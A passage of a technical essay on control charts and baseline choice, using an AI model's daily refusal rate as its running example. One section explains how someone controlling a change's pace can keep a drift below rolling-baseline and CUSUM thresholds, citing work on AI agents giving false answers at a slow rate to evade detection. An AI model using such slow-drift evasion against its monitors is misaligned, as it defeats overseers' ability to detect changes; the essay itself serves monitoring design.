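In the assistant's case, $b$ is 0.01 percentage points a day, or 0.0145 sigma. The upper limit is 2.07 percentage points above the original mean. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

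| Reference | Day 100 | Day 207 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 2.07 | 3.65 |
| Expanding, after 30 stable days | 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Rolling, 90 days | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rolling, 30 days | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The gap reaches 2.07 points after about 386 days with the expanding baseline, by which time the assistant already refuses 8.9% of the prompts. The gap never reaches 2.07 points with the 30-day baseline.

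A constant gap of 0.16 percentage points, or 0.22 sigma, raises the chance of an alarm on a Shewhart chart only slightly, from one day in 370 to about one in 295. A team would need many years of data to tell these rates apart. Lengthening the window to 90 days raises the chance to about one in 100. The window would have to be 413 days long for the gap to reach three sigma, and a baseline that long barely adapts to anything within a year.

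Exponentially weighted baselines behave the same way. If the reference is the previous value of an EWMA with weight $\lambda$, a steady drift of $b$ per day eventually produces a constant gap of $b/\lambda$ between the current value and the reference. With a weight of 0.1, the gap is ten days' drift, the same as with a 19-day rolling baseline.

Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, use a reference of this type for processes whose successive values depend on each other, such as processor temperatures. They list two benefits that are hard to reconcile: the chart is more sensitive to gradual drifts, and it can keep a slowly and steadily changing process in control. The constant gap supports the claim of tolerance but gives no reason to expect sensitivity to a long drift, and their comparisons concentrate on moderate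 and large shifts.

Their improved version also suppresses further alarms for a set number of points after each alarm, to prevent a burst of them while the process moves to a new level. However, if an engineer wrongly dismisses the first alarm, the reference may have adapted to the fault before alarms resume.

Someone who controls the speed of a change can exploit the constant gap. To move the mean by a total of $D$, they can spread the change over $T$ points, which makes the gap to a rolling baseline $D(w+1)/(2T)$. They can make this gap as small as they like by increasing $T$. Helm and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of AI agents in which some agents begin to give false answers at a low, constant rate. Their theorem requires enough such agents, limits how far the system can move, and assumes that the displacement is proportional to the expected number of false answers. An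 accidental drift at the same speed produces the same gap, so it can escape notice too.

### When sigma comes from the same window

The calculations for steady drift have used a fixed sigma. Many charts re-estimate sigma from the same window as the mean, so the drift also widens the limits.

Without any noise, $w$ points that rise by $b$ at each step have a sample standard deviation of $b\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}$. Dividing the gap by this gives

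$$\frac{b(w+1)/2}{b\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(w+1)}{w}}.$$

When a steady drift fills the baseline window, the next day's value lies 1.76 estimated sigmas from the baseline mean for a 30-day window and 1.79 for a 14-day window. This ratio approaches 1.73 as the window grows. The speed of the drift doesn't affect it, because a faster drift increases the distance and the sigma in the same proportion. Noise in real data adds to the estimated sigma and makes the ratio smaller. A steady drift that fills the window can therefore never cross three-sigma limits by itself.

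Once a steep drift fills the baseline window, the chart can raise fewer alarms than it would with no drift. Suppose the assistant's refusal rate rises by half a sigma a day, or about ten percentage points a month. When the drift has filled a 30-day window, each new point lies on average 7.8 true sigma above the baseline mean, but the estimated sigma is 4.5 times the true one. This puts the upper limit 13.5 true sigma above the baseline mean, so a new point would need a chance deviation of 5.8 true sigma to cause an alarm. The chart will usually have raised an alarm in the first two weeks, while most of the baseline data still came from before the drift. If the team dismisses that alarm as false, it is unlikely to get another.

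If an expanding baseline re-estimates sigma from all its data, the ratio of its gap to the estimated sigma also approaches 1.73. The gap keeps growing in the long run, but this no longer guarantees an alarm because the estimated sigma grows in proportion. A long stable record before the drift helps by keeping the estimate of sigma low at first, so the gap may cross the limits before drifting data make up a large part of the baseline.

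The team can avoid this problem by estimating sigma from variation within each day. For the assistant, the team can use the formula for a refusal count, or run the prompts several times on the same day and measure how much the results differ. A drift of 0.01 percentage points a day adds almost nothing to these estimates. However, they also leave out real differences between days, such as those caused by server load. If these differences are large, the limits will be too narrow.

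An estimate of sigma based on the average absolute difference between successive days includes such differences, and drift barely affects it. Even a drift of half a sigma a day raises the estimate by only about 6%. But as the previous section showed, it underestimates sigma when the data are autocorrelated. A team with a long stable reference can avoid both problems by estimating sigma once from that reference and keeping it fixed while the mean adapts.

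A good estimate of sigma only stops the limits from widening automatically. Even with the true sigma, a 30-day window lets the gap reach three sigma only if the mean drifts by at least 0.19 sigma a day. For the assistant, that is 0.13 percentage points a day, or 13 times the drift in the running example.

### A CUSUM on the rolling gap

A CUSUM can detect a gap that is constant and well below three sigma. Whether it does so quickly depends on how the gap compares with the allowance $k$. Let $g$ be the gap in units of sigma:

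$$g = \frac{b(w+1)}{2\sigma}.$$

If $g$ is larger than $k$, the upper sum rises by $g-k$ per point on average and eventually passes $h$. If $g$ is smaller than $k$, the sum keeps falling back to zero and passes $h$ only when several high points come close together.

The assistant's 30-day baseline gives $g = 0.22$, well below the usual $k = 0.5$. The average time between alarms falls from 370 days to about 140, by Siegmund's approximation. This effect is larger than on the Shewhart chart, but the team still gets only two or three alarms a year and has little reason to connect them with a drift.

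The window must be at least 68 days long for $g$ to exceed 0.5. With a 90-day window, $g$ is 0.66, and once the gap has reached this size, the CUSUM raises an alarm after only about 20 days on average. The longer window therefore helps a CUSUM much more than it helps a Shewhart chart.

Lowering $k$ also makes a smaller gap detectable, but the team then needs a higher $h$ to prevent extra false alarms. It should find $h$ by simulation, because the usual formulas assume independent points. Successive gaps to a 30-day baseline are not independent, because neighbouring baselines share 29 of their 30 points. This dependence matters most when $k$ is small and the chart adds up evidence over periods longer than the window.

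Helm and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows $k$ can keep the gap below it. They suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, since one may detect a pace of change that the other misses. Running both may make an attack harder to plan, but it does little against a drift slow enough to keep the gap far below both $k$ and the Shewhart limit.

### How quickly a fixed reference reveals a drift

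The assistant's mean takes 207 days to reach the fixed upper limit, but a chart with a fixed reference usually raises an alarm much earlier because random variation pushes single points over the limit first. The chance of an alarm changes every day, so the simple formula for the ARL no longer applies.

Statisticians have calculated these delays since at least 1984, when Bissell noted in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* that the known run lengths were for sudden shifts, although many real faults develop gradually. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991) compared several types of chart in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*. The table uses their results for the Shewhart chart, reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, and for the EWMA, reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.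 The Shewhart chart without extra rules and both EWMAs have an in-control ARL of 465. The "four of five" rule adds an alarm when four of five successive points lie more than about one sigma from the mean on the same side.

| Drift per point, in sigma | Shewhart | Shewhart with "four of five" rule | EWMA, $\lambda = 0.133$ | EWMA, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 105 | 77 | 103 |
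| 0.0133 | 80 | 61 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.0178 | 66 | 50 | 38 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The assistant's drift of 0.0145 sigma a day lies between the second and third rows. Interpolating between them, the plain Shewhart chart takes about 75 days on average to detect the drift, by which time the refusal rate has reached about 5.75%. The EWMA with the smaller weight takes about 43 days, when the rate is about 5.43%. A Shewhart chart with a 30-day rolling baseline would take about 295 days. The rate would then be close to 8%, and the alarm would still be hard to distinguish from a false one.

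The CUSUM performs about as well as the EWMA. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reprints results that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for charts that detect only increases and have an in-control ARL of about 1,730. At a drift of 0.01 sigma per point, the average delay was 57 points for a CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and 69 for one with $k = 0.75$. The EWMAs took 56 points with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.035 and 66 with a weight of 0.23. At a drift of one sigma per point, the CUSUM with $k = 0.75$ was faster, taking 3.5 points compared with 4.6 for $k = 0.25$. A team that worries mainly about slow drift should therefore choose a small $k$ or a small $\lambda$.

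With a fixed reference, slower drifts take longer to detect, but the process has moved less by the time of the alarm. For an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.047$ and an in-control ARL of 500, F. F. Gan's results from 1991, which Knoth also reprints, show the following:

| Drift per point, in sigma | Average delay, in points | Total drift after that delay, in sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 53 | 0.53 |
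| 0.001 | 185 | 0.19 |

The total in the last row is small partly because some alarms would have happened anyway, since even a stable process produces one every 500 points on average. But a slow drift also allows more time for evidence to accumulate in the chart. With a rolling baseline, a slower drift instead leads to a larger total drift before an alarm, because the gap between the baseline and the current data is smaller.

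Charts based on likelihood ratios compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. One of them, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, adds up this evidence over all the times at which a change could have begun. In 100 million simulated runs reported on RDocumentation, a help site for statistical software, a Shiryaev–Roberts chart with an in-control ARL of 500 took an average of 50 points to detect a drift of 0.01 sigma per point and 177 points to detect a drift of 0.001. These delays are slightly shorter than Gan's EWMA figures, perhaps partly because the Shiryaev–Roberts chart detects changes in only one direction, while Gan's EWMA detects them in both.

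A chart can also fit a trend line from each possible starting time and test whether the best line fits the data better than a constant mean. When the team allows very few false alarms, this approach has the best overall performance against linear drift, but it requires more computation than a CUSUM. Switching between good charts with a fixed reference changes performance much less than replacing that reference with a short rolling baseline.

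An alarm that goes off when seven successive points are in rising order is almost useless for detecting drift this slow. In a stable process, any given seven successive points have a one in 5,040 chance of being in rising order. The assistant's drift raises this only to about one in 4,200, because the daily noise is about 70 times as large as the daily change.

All these delays hold only if the reference is exactly right. A 30-day reference mean is typically off by 0.18 sigma, which equals about 13 days of drift, so the alarm would come roughly two weeks earlier or later than the published figures, depending on the direction of the error.

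## What if the reference data were already contaminated?

A reference is affected by *contamination* when it includes out-of-control data. Collecting more data reduces chance errors, but it doesn't reduce errors from contamination if the same share of the new data is bad. Suppose a server fault raised the assistant's refusal rate on three of the 30 days in Phase I and nobody noticed. A 30-day rolling baseline drops those days within a month, although it can take in other bad days later. A fixed reference keeps them until the team resets it.

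### Limits off centre and limits too wide

If the fault raises the refusal rate by three sigma, to 7.07%, on those three days, it distorts the estimates of both the mean and sigma.

The estimated mean rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 sigma. If sigma is still correct, the limits move up by the same amount, to 3.3 sigma above the true mean and 2.7 below it. A Shewhart chart then takes 92 days on average to detect a one-sigma rise, up from 44. It also raises more false alarms, because ordinary low days cross the lower limit more often, and the in-control ARL falls from 370 to about 250. By Siegmund's approximation, the CUSUM's in-control ARL falls further, to about 90, and its delay for a one-sigma rise grows from 10 days to 18.

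The error in sigma has a larger effect on the Shewhart chart. If a share $p$ of the reference points lies $d$ sigma too high, the estimated variance is about

$$\hat\sigma^2 \approx \sigma^2\left[1 + p(1-p)d^2\right] = \sigma^2\,[1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 9] = 1.81\,\sigma^2.$$

The estimated sigma is therefore 35% too high, and the limits lie 4.04 true sigma from the centre. Even if the mean is correct, a one-sigma rise takes about 830 days to detect. False alarms almost disappear, so the team has little reason to suspect the limits.

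With both errors, the upper limit is 8.0% instead of 7.07%, and the delay in detecting a one-sigma rise is about 2,350 days. If the same server fault returns and stays, the chart takes 11 days on average to detect it instead of two.

Some ways of estimating sigma avoid most of this error. The formula for a refusal count depends only on the mean, so here it gives a sigma 2% too high. The method that uses differences between successive days gives a sigma about 12% too high if the three bad days were consecutive, because only the start and end of the fault produce large differences. If the bad days were scattered, they produce six large differences and the error is 35% again.

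### Masking

A team might expect its control limits to expose the bad days. But the bad days also widen the limits, which can hide them, an effect that statisticians call *masking*. Suppose $k$ of $n$ reference points share the same wrong value and all the others are identical. Each bad point then lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{nk}}$$

estimated sigma from the estimated mean. The size of the fault cancels out. With 30 days, one bad day lies 5.3 estimated sigma away and two lie 3.7 away, but three lie only 2.95 away. Three-sigma limits would miss these three days even if the assistant had refused every prompt on each of them. A person looking at the plot would see the problem immediately, but an automatic rule would not. In a reference of only ten days, even a single bad day can't cross the limits.

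With the milder fault of three sigma, each bad day has about a 9% chance of crossing the contaminated limits, so there is a 75% chance that all three bad days stay inside them. With correct limits, that chance would be about 12%.

Schoonhoven and Does (2012), in *A Robust Standard Deviation Control Chart*, work through a real case of masking, with 20 samples of four measurements each from a plastics process. They estimate sigma from the range of each sample. The average estimate is 8.96, which puts the upper limit for a single sample at 20.8. The third sample's estimate, 28.7, is above this limit, while the fourth's, 18.9, is below it. After they remove the third sample, the limit drops to 18.4, and the fourth sample now exceeds it. Removing the fourth sample lowers the average estimate to 7.31, and no other sample exceeds the new limit.

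### Cleaning the reference step by step

For the assistant, Phase I cleaning could go as follows:

1. Calculate provisional limits from estimates that a few bad days barely affect. For charts of sample means, Nazir, Schoonhoven and colleagues, in *Quality quandaries*, start from a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values at both ends.
2. Look for the cause of every day outside the limits, for example in the provider's incident log.
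3. Remove the days with a cause that does not belong to normal operation, and record the reason.
4. Recalculate the limits and repeat until no new day needs removing.
5. Calculate the final mean and sigma from the remaining days.

Simulated data have no incident log, so simulation studies skip the second step and delete everything outside the limits. With three-sigma limits, this does little harm to a clean reference, because the standard deviation of the remaining points is only about 1% too low. If a team uses two-sigma limits to catch more bad days, the standard deviation is 12% too low, which reduces the Shewhart chart's in-control ARL to about 120.

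An automatic rule can easily discard good measurements, as the plastics data show. Deleting the third and fourth samples removes eight measurements, although only one in each sample is far from the others. A rule that screens individual measurements deletes three and gives a sigma of 6.55. A third rule, which Schoonhoven and Does recommend overall, first checks the spread of the middle values in each sample. It deletes the sample 240, 238, 240, 243 because the two middle values are equal and so have zero spread. Schoonhoven and Does point out that one data set cannot settle which rule works best.

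If the refusal rate is normally higher at weekends, deleting days with high rates may also leave only weekdays in the reference data, causing false alarms at weekends.

### Robust estimators

A *robust* estimator is one that a few extreme values cannot change much. The median is robust, and so is a trimmed mean if it leaves out enough points. For sigma, a common choice is the *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

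$$\hat\sigma_{\text{MAD}} = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|x_i - \text{median}(x)|$$

The constant makes the result equal sigma, on average in large samples, when the data follow a normal distribution.

The three bad days in the assistant's contaminated reference shift the ordinary mean by 0.30 sigma. A mean that leaves out the three highest and three lowest days shifts by about 0.19 sigma, and the median by about 0.14 sigma. The table compares the resulting Shewhart charts, ignoring chance error.

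| Reference | Error in sigma | Delay, one-sigma rise | Delay, three-sigma rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 44 days | 2 days |
| Contaminated, mean and standard deviation | +35% | 2,350 days | 11 days |
| Contaminated, median and MAD | +14% | 190 days | 3.5 days |

The median and MAD reduce the effect of contamination but do not remove it. They are also less precise on clean data. Park, Ouyang and Wang (2022), in *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes*, found that on normal data the median has about 68% of the mean's efficiency and the MAD about 39% of the standard deviation's. The MAD therefore needs about 2.6 times as many points to match the standard deviation's precision. With 30 clean days, its typical error in sigma is about 21%, compared with 13% for the standard deviation.

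Two other estimators lose less efficiency. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of the averages of all pairs of points, is about 94% efficient. The Shamos estimator, which calculates sigma from the median distance between pairs, is about 78% efficient.

Another solution is to use robust estimates only to find the bad points, then calculate the ordinary standard deviation from the rest. Schoonhoven and Does (2013) do this in *A robust Xbar control chart*, with a small correction for the good extreme values that the screening removes.

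### How much contamination delays detection

Schoonhoven and Does tested their screening rule on charts that monitor a process's standard deviation. Each simulated reference had 50 samples of five measurements, with 6% of the data contaminated. The table gives the ARL after the standard deviation rises by 40%.

| Contamination in the reference | Ordinary estimate | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 17.4 |
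| Scattered values with four times the normal spread | 303 | 25.6 |
| Scattered values with large upward errors | 266 | 21.9 |
| Three whole samples with four times the normal spread | 308 | 20.4 |
| Scattered values shifted by four sigma | 335 | 63.5 |

Screening barely affects performance on clean data and prevents most of the delay in detection, though scattered shifts still more than triple that delay. Without screening, some charts raise fewer alarms after the process deteriorates than before. With the first type of contamination, the average run length (ARL) is 297 when the process is in control and 425 when its standard deviation has increased by 20%. This happens because the chart's lower limit is too high, so samples with a normal spread often fall below it, and a moderate increase in spread moves them back inside the limits.

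The 2013 study by Schoonhoven and Does gives similar results for charts of the mean. The reference again has 50 samples of five, and the mean shifts by half the standard deviation of a single measurement. When 5% of the reference values come from a distribution with four times the normal spread, the average delay in detecting the shift rises from 45 samples to 441 without screening, and from 48 to 71 with it. When five whole samples are bad instead, the average delay is 828 samples without screening and 68 with it.

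In *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, Alakent and Mutlu (2016) used heavier contamination, drawing 20% of the reference samples from a distribution with up to four times the normal spread. After the process's standard deviation rose by 40%, the ordinary chart had an average run length (ARL) of 114.9 with moderate contamination and 470.8 with high contamination. They plot the ARL for a clean reference but don't give the number. Schoonhoven and Does found an ARL of 17.5 for the same rise with samples of five, which gives a rough idea of it. The lowest ARL Alakent and Mutlu report is 66.2, from a chart that used a robust average of the sample standard deviations.

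Robust methods did much worse when the bad values were scattered across samples. At the highest contamination, the ordinary chart's average run length was 480.9, and the best robust combination reduced it only to 287.5. If one value in five is bad, about two-thirds of samples of five contain at least one bad value, so few clean samples remain for comparison.

A single extreme value can spoil the ordinary estimates. Park and colleagues added 20 sigma to one of 150 reference measurements, which makes the estimated sigma more than a third too high. The mean in-control ARL rose from 369 to 15,166 with the ordinary estimates, but only from 481 to 529 with the median and MAD, and from 386 to 474 with the Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos estimators. They did not measure detection delays here, but a chart that almost never raises an alarm in control will usually be slow to detect a real shift.

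All four studies simulate independent, normally distributed measurements grouped into samples. A team that records only one refusal rate per day cannot compare measurements within a sample, so it can use only part of the screening that worked best.

### What these methods cannot repair

Robust estimators rely on most of the reference data being good. An estimator's *breakdown point* is the largest share of the data that can be arbitrarily bad without making the result arbitrarily wrong. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) derive exact formulas for it in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*. With 30 days of data, the median and MAD can withstand 14 bad days, the Hodges–Lehmann and Shamos estimators eight, and the mean none. But withstanding bad days only means that the error stays finite. If 14 of the 30 days are three sigma too high, the median is still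 off by about 1.3 sigma.

If the fault was present on all 30 days, the reference contains no evidence of it. The limits centre on 7.07% whichever estimator the team uses, and the first real alarm will probably come when the provider repairs the fault. The team can discover the error only with outside information, such as results from an earlier version of the model or a standard for acceptable refusals. A language-model dialogue that declines from its first turn has the same problem, because it contains no healthy stretch for comparison.

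Reference data that drift throughout Phase I are also hard to clean, because no single day looks unusual. Suppose the refusal rate rises by 0.1 sigma a day. The estimated sigma is then about a third too high, and the last day is on average only 1.1 estimated sigma above the mean. Switching to the MAD does not help, because it gives almost the same sigma.

Drift shows up in the order of the daily rates. The mean, median, standard deviation and MAD don't depend on that order, so Phase I also needs a test that does. The simplest is to fit a straight line to the daily rates. With 30 independent points, the standard error of the slope is about 0.021 sigma a day, so a drift of 0.1 sigma a day stands out at 4.7 standard errors. Slow natural swings can also look like a trend, so the team should look for a cause before it rejects the reference.

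*Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (Wu, 2025) proposes tests that do not require normally distributed data. The tests use a threshold to mark each point as high or not high. If the process was stable and the points are independent, every ordering of these marks is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the data. One test counts the separate runs of high points and raises an alarm if there are too few. The other slides a window along the data and raises an alarm if any window contains too many high points.

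Wu applies both to 40 sample means of piston-ring diameters, with the highest eight marked as high. Five of the eight fall within a window of six samples, which has a probability of 1.2% in a stable process. The windows that reach this count cover samples 34 to 40, so the team knows where to look for a cause. However, the result depends on the settings. With 12 points marked as high and a window of ten, the probability is 5.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

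In simulations of sudden shifts, these tests detected more shifts than three earlier methods did when the data had heavy tails, but fewer when the data were skewed. A steady drift should also trigger the tests, because it gathers the high points at one end of the reference data. Wu did not simulate a steady drift, so how often the tests would detect one is unknown.

Any of these tests can miss a very slow drift if the reference period is short. The assistant's drift of 0.0145 sigma a day produces an expected slope of 0.7 standard errors over 30 days. Phase I would have to last about 80 days for the expected slope to reach three standard errors, and by then the refusal rate would have risen by 0.8 percentage points.

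## What happens when a chart updates on data it has wrongly accepted?

Out-of-control data can also enter a reference after Phase I, when a team adds new points that it believes are in control. Gated updating tests new points before adding them, but any test sometimes passes bad data. Each mistake weakens the next test, because the reference now includes some out-of-control data. The damage depends mainly on how many bad points pass the test before the chart raises an alarm.

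### The control limits as a gate

The simplest rule for updating a chart is to accept every point that raises no alarm. In 2019 Huberts and colleagues simulated 16 versions of this policy, with 100,000 charts of each type per version. Each chart started with 5 or 200 clean samples of five measurements each, then monitored and updated until it had used 2,000 samples in total. In four versions the process stayed in control. In the other 12, a fault could begin at any sample, with a probability of 1% or 10%, and lasted until the chart raised an alarm.

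The faults raised the mean by 0.5, 2 or 3 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. The chart plots means of five measurements, which vary less than single measurements, so these shifts are 1.1, 4.5 and 6.7 sigma on the chart.

In half of the versions, the operator cannot find the cause of an alarm. The point that triggered the alarm stays out of the reference, but earlier points from the same fault stay in. In the other half, the operator always finds the cause. After a false alarm, the operator puts the point back in the reference. After a true alarm, the operator removes every point since the fault began.

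The table shows charts that started with five samples. The first number is the mean in-control ARL after all the updates. The number in brackets is the average number of points per false alarm, calculated from the mean false-alarm rate.

| Faults during updating | Cause traced? | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 371 (368) | 346 (364) | 345 (368) |
| Rare, 1.1 sigma | No | 143 (99) | 189 (200) | 155 (125) |
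| Rare, 1.1 sigma | Yes | 369 (351) | 344 (362) | 343 (356) |
| Rare, 4.5 sigma | No | 371 (369) | 309 (353) | 286 (344) |
| Frequent, 6.7 sigma | No | 371 (368) | 178 (281) | 23 (71) |
| Frequent, 6.7 sigma | Yes | 370 (368) | 344 (364) | 342 (368) |

When the process stayed in control, charts that started with five samples and kept updating ended up as accurate as charts with a fixed reference of 2,000. A Shewhart chart's conditional ARL was between 335 and 408 in the middle 80% of cases, compared with 335 to 409 for the large fixed reference. Leaving false alarms out of the reference made no visible difference.

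Tracing causes also protects all three charts. Without it, the EWMA does worst when large faults are frequent and the Shewhart chart does worst when small faults are rare.

The EWMA's ARL of 23 is probably too low, because the counted false alarms imply a mean ARL of at least 71. Even at 71, the chart raises five times as many false alarms as intended. The CUSUM and EWMA run lengths for fixed references are probably too low as well.

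### Why the best chart for one fault is the worst for another

A fault in these simulations lasts until the chart detects it, so the chart's own speed determines how much bad data enters the reference.

With 1.1-sigma faults and 200 starting samples, the Shewhart chart raised an alarm on 1.67% of out-of-control samples. An average fault therefore lasted about 60 samples, and the chart admitted the first 59 to its reference data. Each sample had a 1% chance of starting a fault, so about 99 good samples came between faults, and more than a third of the new reference data was bad. This share raises the reference mean by about 0.38 sigma, which would lower the ARL to about 210, close to the simulated value of 208. The CUSUM raised an alarm on 12% of out-of-control samples, so it admitted only about seven bad samples per fault.

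Contamination also slows detection, which lets in more contamination. With correct limits, the Shewhart chart would raise an alarm on 3% of out-of-control samples, and the average fault would last 33 samples. Charts that started with only five samples, and whose operators could not trace causes, raised an alarm on 1.07% of out-of-control samples, and the average fault lasted about 93 samples.

When a fault shifts the data by 6.7 sigma, the Shewhart chart nearly always detects it on the first sample, so it accepts almost no bad data. The EWMA gives each new point a weight of only 0.1, so the first bad sample moves the plotted average by about 0.67 sigma. The limit is at 0.62 sigma, and chance variation often keeps the average inside it. The EWMA then accepts the bad sample before the next one raises an alarm. In the version with five starting samples, this happened about 0.43 times per fault,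 and a new fault began after about nine good samples. About one in 22 accepted samples was bad, enough to raise the reference mean by 0.3 sigma. That is half the distance from the centre to the limit on the EWMA, but only a tenth on a Shewhart chart.

These results suggest checking each point with both a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM, and admitting it only if neither raises an alarm. The Shewhart chart would keep out large sudden faults, and the CUSUM would catch small lasting ones sooner. Huberts and colleagues did not simulate this combination. They recommend updating whenever the team can trace causes. If it can't, they consider the Shewhart chart safe only for large shifts and prefer the other two charts for small ones.

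A team that monitors a hosted model often cannot trace causes, because the provider may change the model without announcing it. Tracing was also perfect in the simulations, but a real team would have to estimate when the fault began. The last point at which a CUSUM was zero gives a rough estimate, but each day of error leaves a bad point in the reference or discards a good one.

### A gate that waits

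Control limits are poor at keeping small shifts out of the baseline because they are applied to each point separately as it arrives. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, wait to add new points to the baseline until they have tested them as a group.

A chart with a short reference needs wider limits, which delay detection. Adding to the reference during monitoring is meant to reduce this delay, because the limits can then narrow again. The *Supplementary Material* tabulates the extra width. For a Shewhart chart with a target ARL of 500, the limits would lie at 3.09 sigma if the team knew the true mean and sigma. They start 0.41 sigma wider with 50 reference points and 0.10 sigma wider with 500. For a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, the limit of 5.07 grows by 2.9 with 50 reference points, which delays detection of a one-sigma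 shift by about six more points.

Let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the current reference estimates and $d$ the number of points since the last update. The chart updates its reference at time $i$ if

$$\sum_{j=i-d+1}^{i}\left(\frac{x_j-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)^2 < A\,d - B.$$

Capizzi and Masarotto propose $A = 1.5$ and $B = 50$. The rule then works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference mean from each new point, divide by the reference sigma and square the result. If the process is in control and the estimates are accurate, the average result is 1.
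2. Add up these squares since the last update.
3. Compare the sum with a threshold that starts at −50 and rises by 1.5 with every point. The threshold stays below zero for the first 33 points, so no update can happen before the 34th.
4. If the sum is below the threshold, add all $d$ points to the reference, recalculate the limits and start a new group.
5. If it is not, leave the reference alone and wait for the next point. The chart keeps monitoring with the old limits.

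When the process is in control, the sum grows by 1 per point and the threshold by 1.5. The threshold starts 50 below the sum and gains 0.5 per point, so the first update comes after about 100 points. $A$ therefore determines which shifts the gate blocks, and $B$ determines how long it waits before updating.

After a lasting shift of $\delta$ sigma, the average square is $1+\delta^2$. The expected wait becomes

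$$d \approx \frac{B}{A-1-\delta^2}.$$

For a half-sigma shift this is 50/(1.5 − 1.25) = 200 points. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) point out in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* that a Shewhart chart with a target ARL of 500 needs 202 points on average to detect the same shift. So on average, the chart accepts the faulty data as normal just before it would have raised an alarm.

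Updating on wrongly accepted data does a lot of damage if the reference is short. Adding 200 points with a half-sigma shift to 50 clean ones raises the reference mean by 0.4 sigma, which leaves a gap of only 0.1 sigma between the reference mean and the shifted data. If the reference already holds 300 clean points, the gap is still 0.3 sigma.

### Which shifts keep the gate shut

The threshold catches up with the sum on average only if $1+\delta^2$ is smaller than $A$. With accurate estimates, the gate therefore stays shut on average only for shifts larger than

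$$\delta = \sqrt{A-1} = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

For the assistant, that is a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to about 5.49%. The gate lets in smaller shifts unless the chart raises an alarm first.

This is a high limit for a group of 200 points. Their mean has a standard error of 0.07 sigma, so with an accurate reference, a simple comparison of means would show a half-sigma shift as a difference of seven standard errors. The rule misses the shift because squaring discards the direction of each deviation, which is what reveals a small lasting shift. However, a comparison of means would also reject good data if the reference mean were wrong, and updating is meant to correct such errors.

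Errors in sigma also change the limit. If the reference overestimates sigma by 35%, as in the contaminated 30-day example, each square is too small and the gate on average admits shifts of up to 1.3 sigma. A contaminated reference is therefore more likely to admit further contamination. If the reference underestimates sigma by more than about 18%, the average square is above 1.5 even in control, so the gate tends to stay shut. About 9% of 30-day references have an error this large. The gate is least likely to admit new data for these references, although their limits are much too narrow and most need correcting.

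### What the gate does to a slow drift

A slow drift behaves differently from a small step, because it keeps moving away from the reference while the gate waits. If the mean rises by $b$ sigma per point and the reference was accurate at the start, the sum after $d$ points is about $d + b^2d^3/3$. The threshold can overtake this only if

$$0.5\,d - \frac{b^2d^3}{3} > 50$$

for some $d$. The left-hand side has a maximum of $0.236/b$, so the gate opens on average only for drifts slower than about 0.0047 sigma per point.

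The assistant drifts by 0.0145 sigma a day, three times the fastest rate that would pass the gate. If the drift begins when a group is almost complete, the gate may accept the first few weeks of drifted data. After that it normally rejects new data, and the chart takes about as long to raise an alarm as it would with a fixed reference.

Data from slower drifts does enter the reference, but only up to a limit. Capizzi and Masarotto add accepted points to the old ones, so the reference is an expanding baseline and lags behind the process by at least half of the total drift. Once this gap approaches 0.71 sigma, the chart permanently stops adding points to the reference. By then the reference mean has risen by at most about 0.7 sigma, if the estimate of sigma is still correct. For the assistant, that is about half a percentage point.

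This protection depends on keeping the old data. If each accepted group replaced the previous reference, the gap at the start of a new group would be only half of the drift during the last one. Any drift slower than about 0.0026 sigma per point could then continue indefinitely without closing the gate. The assistant's refusal rate could rise by two-thirds of a percentage point a year, and the reference would rise with it.

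### When a contaminated update helps

The waiting times so far are averages that assume accurate estimates. Huberts, Goedhart and Does simulated charts with estimated references, running 6,000 for each combination of settings and shift, and recorded whether each chart updated or raised an alarm first. With 50 reference points, a target ARL of 370 and the proposed settings, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated before they detected a half-sigma shift.

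The widened limits partly explain this high figure. For this target, interpolating in the table of extra widths gives limits of about 3.44 sigma. At that width, a half-sigma shift takes about 600 points to detect, compared with 155 at three sigma. The gate is still likely to open after about 200 points.

With only 50 reference points, these charts often performed better than charts that never update, even though they had accepted bad data. Huberts, Goedhart and Does explain why using a shift of a quarter of a sigma, where the first update comes after about 115 points. Those 115 bad points join the original 50, and the reference mean is then 0.17 sigma too high. But with 165 points the guarantee requires limits at only 3.26 estimated sigma, down from 3.61 with 50. The upper limit therefore moves from 3.61 to about 3.43 true sigma above the original mean, and a point from the faulty process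 crosses it nearly twice as often.

The gain comes from a better estimate of sigma, whose typical error falls from 10% to under 6%. The typical error in the reference mean grows from 0.14 sigma to about 0.19, because the shift outweighs the extra precision. The error in sigma matters more because the chart multiplies sigma by more than three to set its limits. A team that charts refusal counts has much less to gain from contaminated data, because it can calculate sigma from the refusal rate. The improved chart is still poor at detecting such a small shift. About one point in 1,400 crosses the upper limit, up from one in 2,600.

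The best settings depend on the size of the reference and of the shift:
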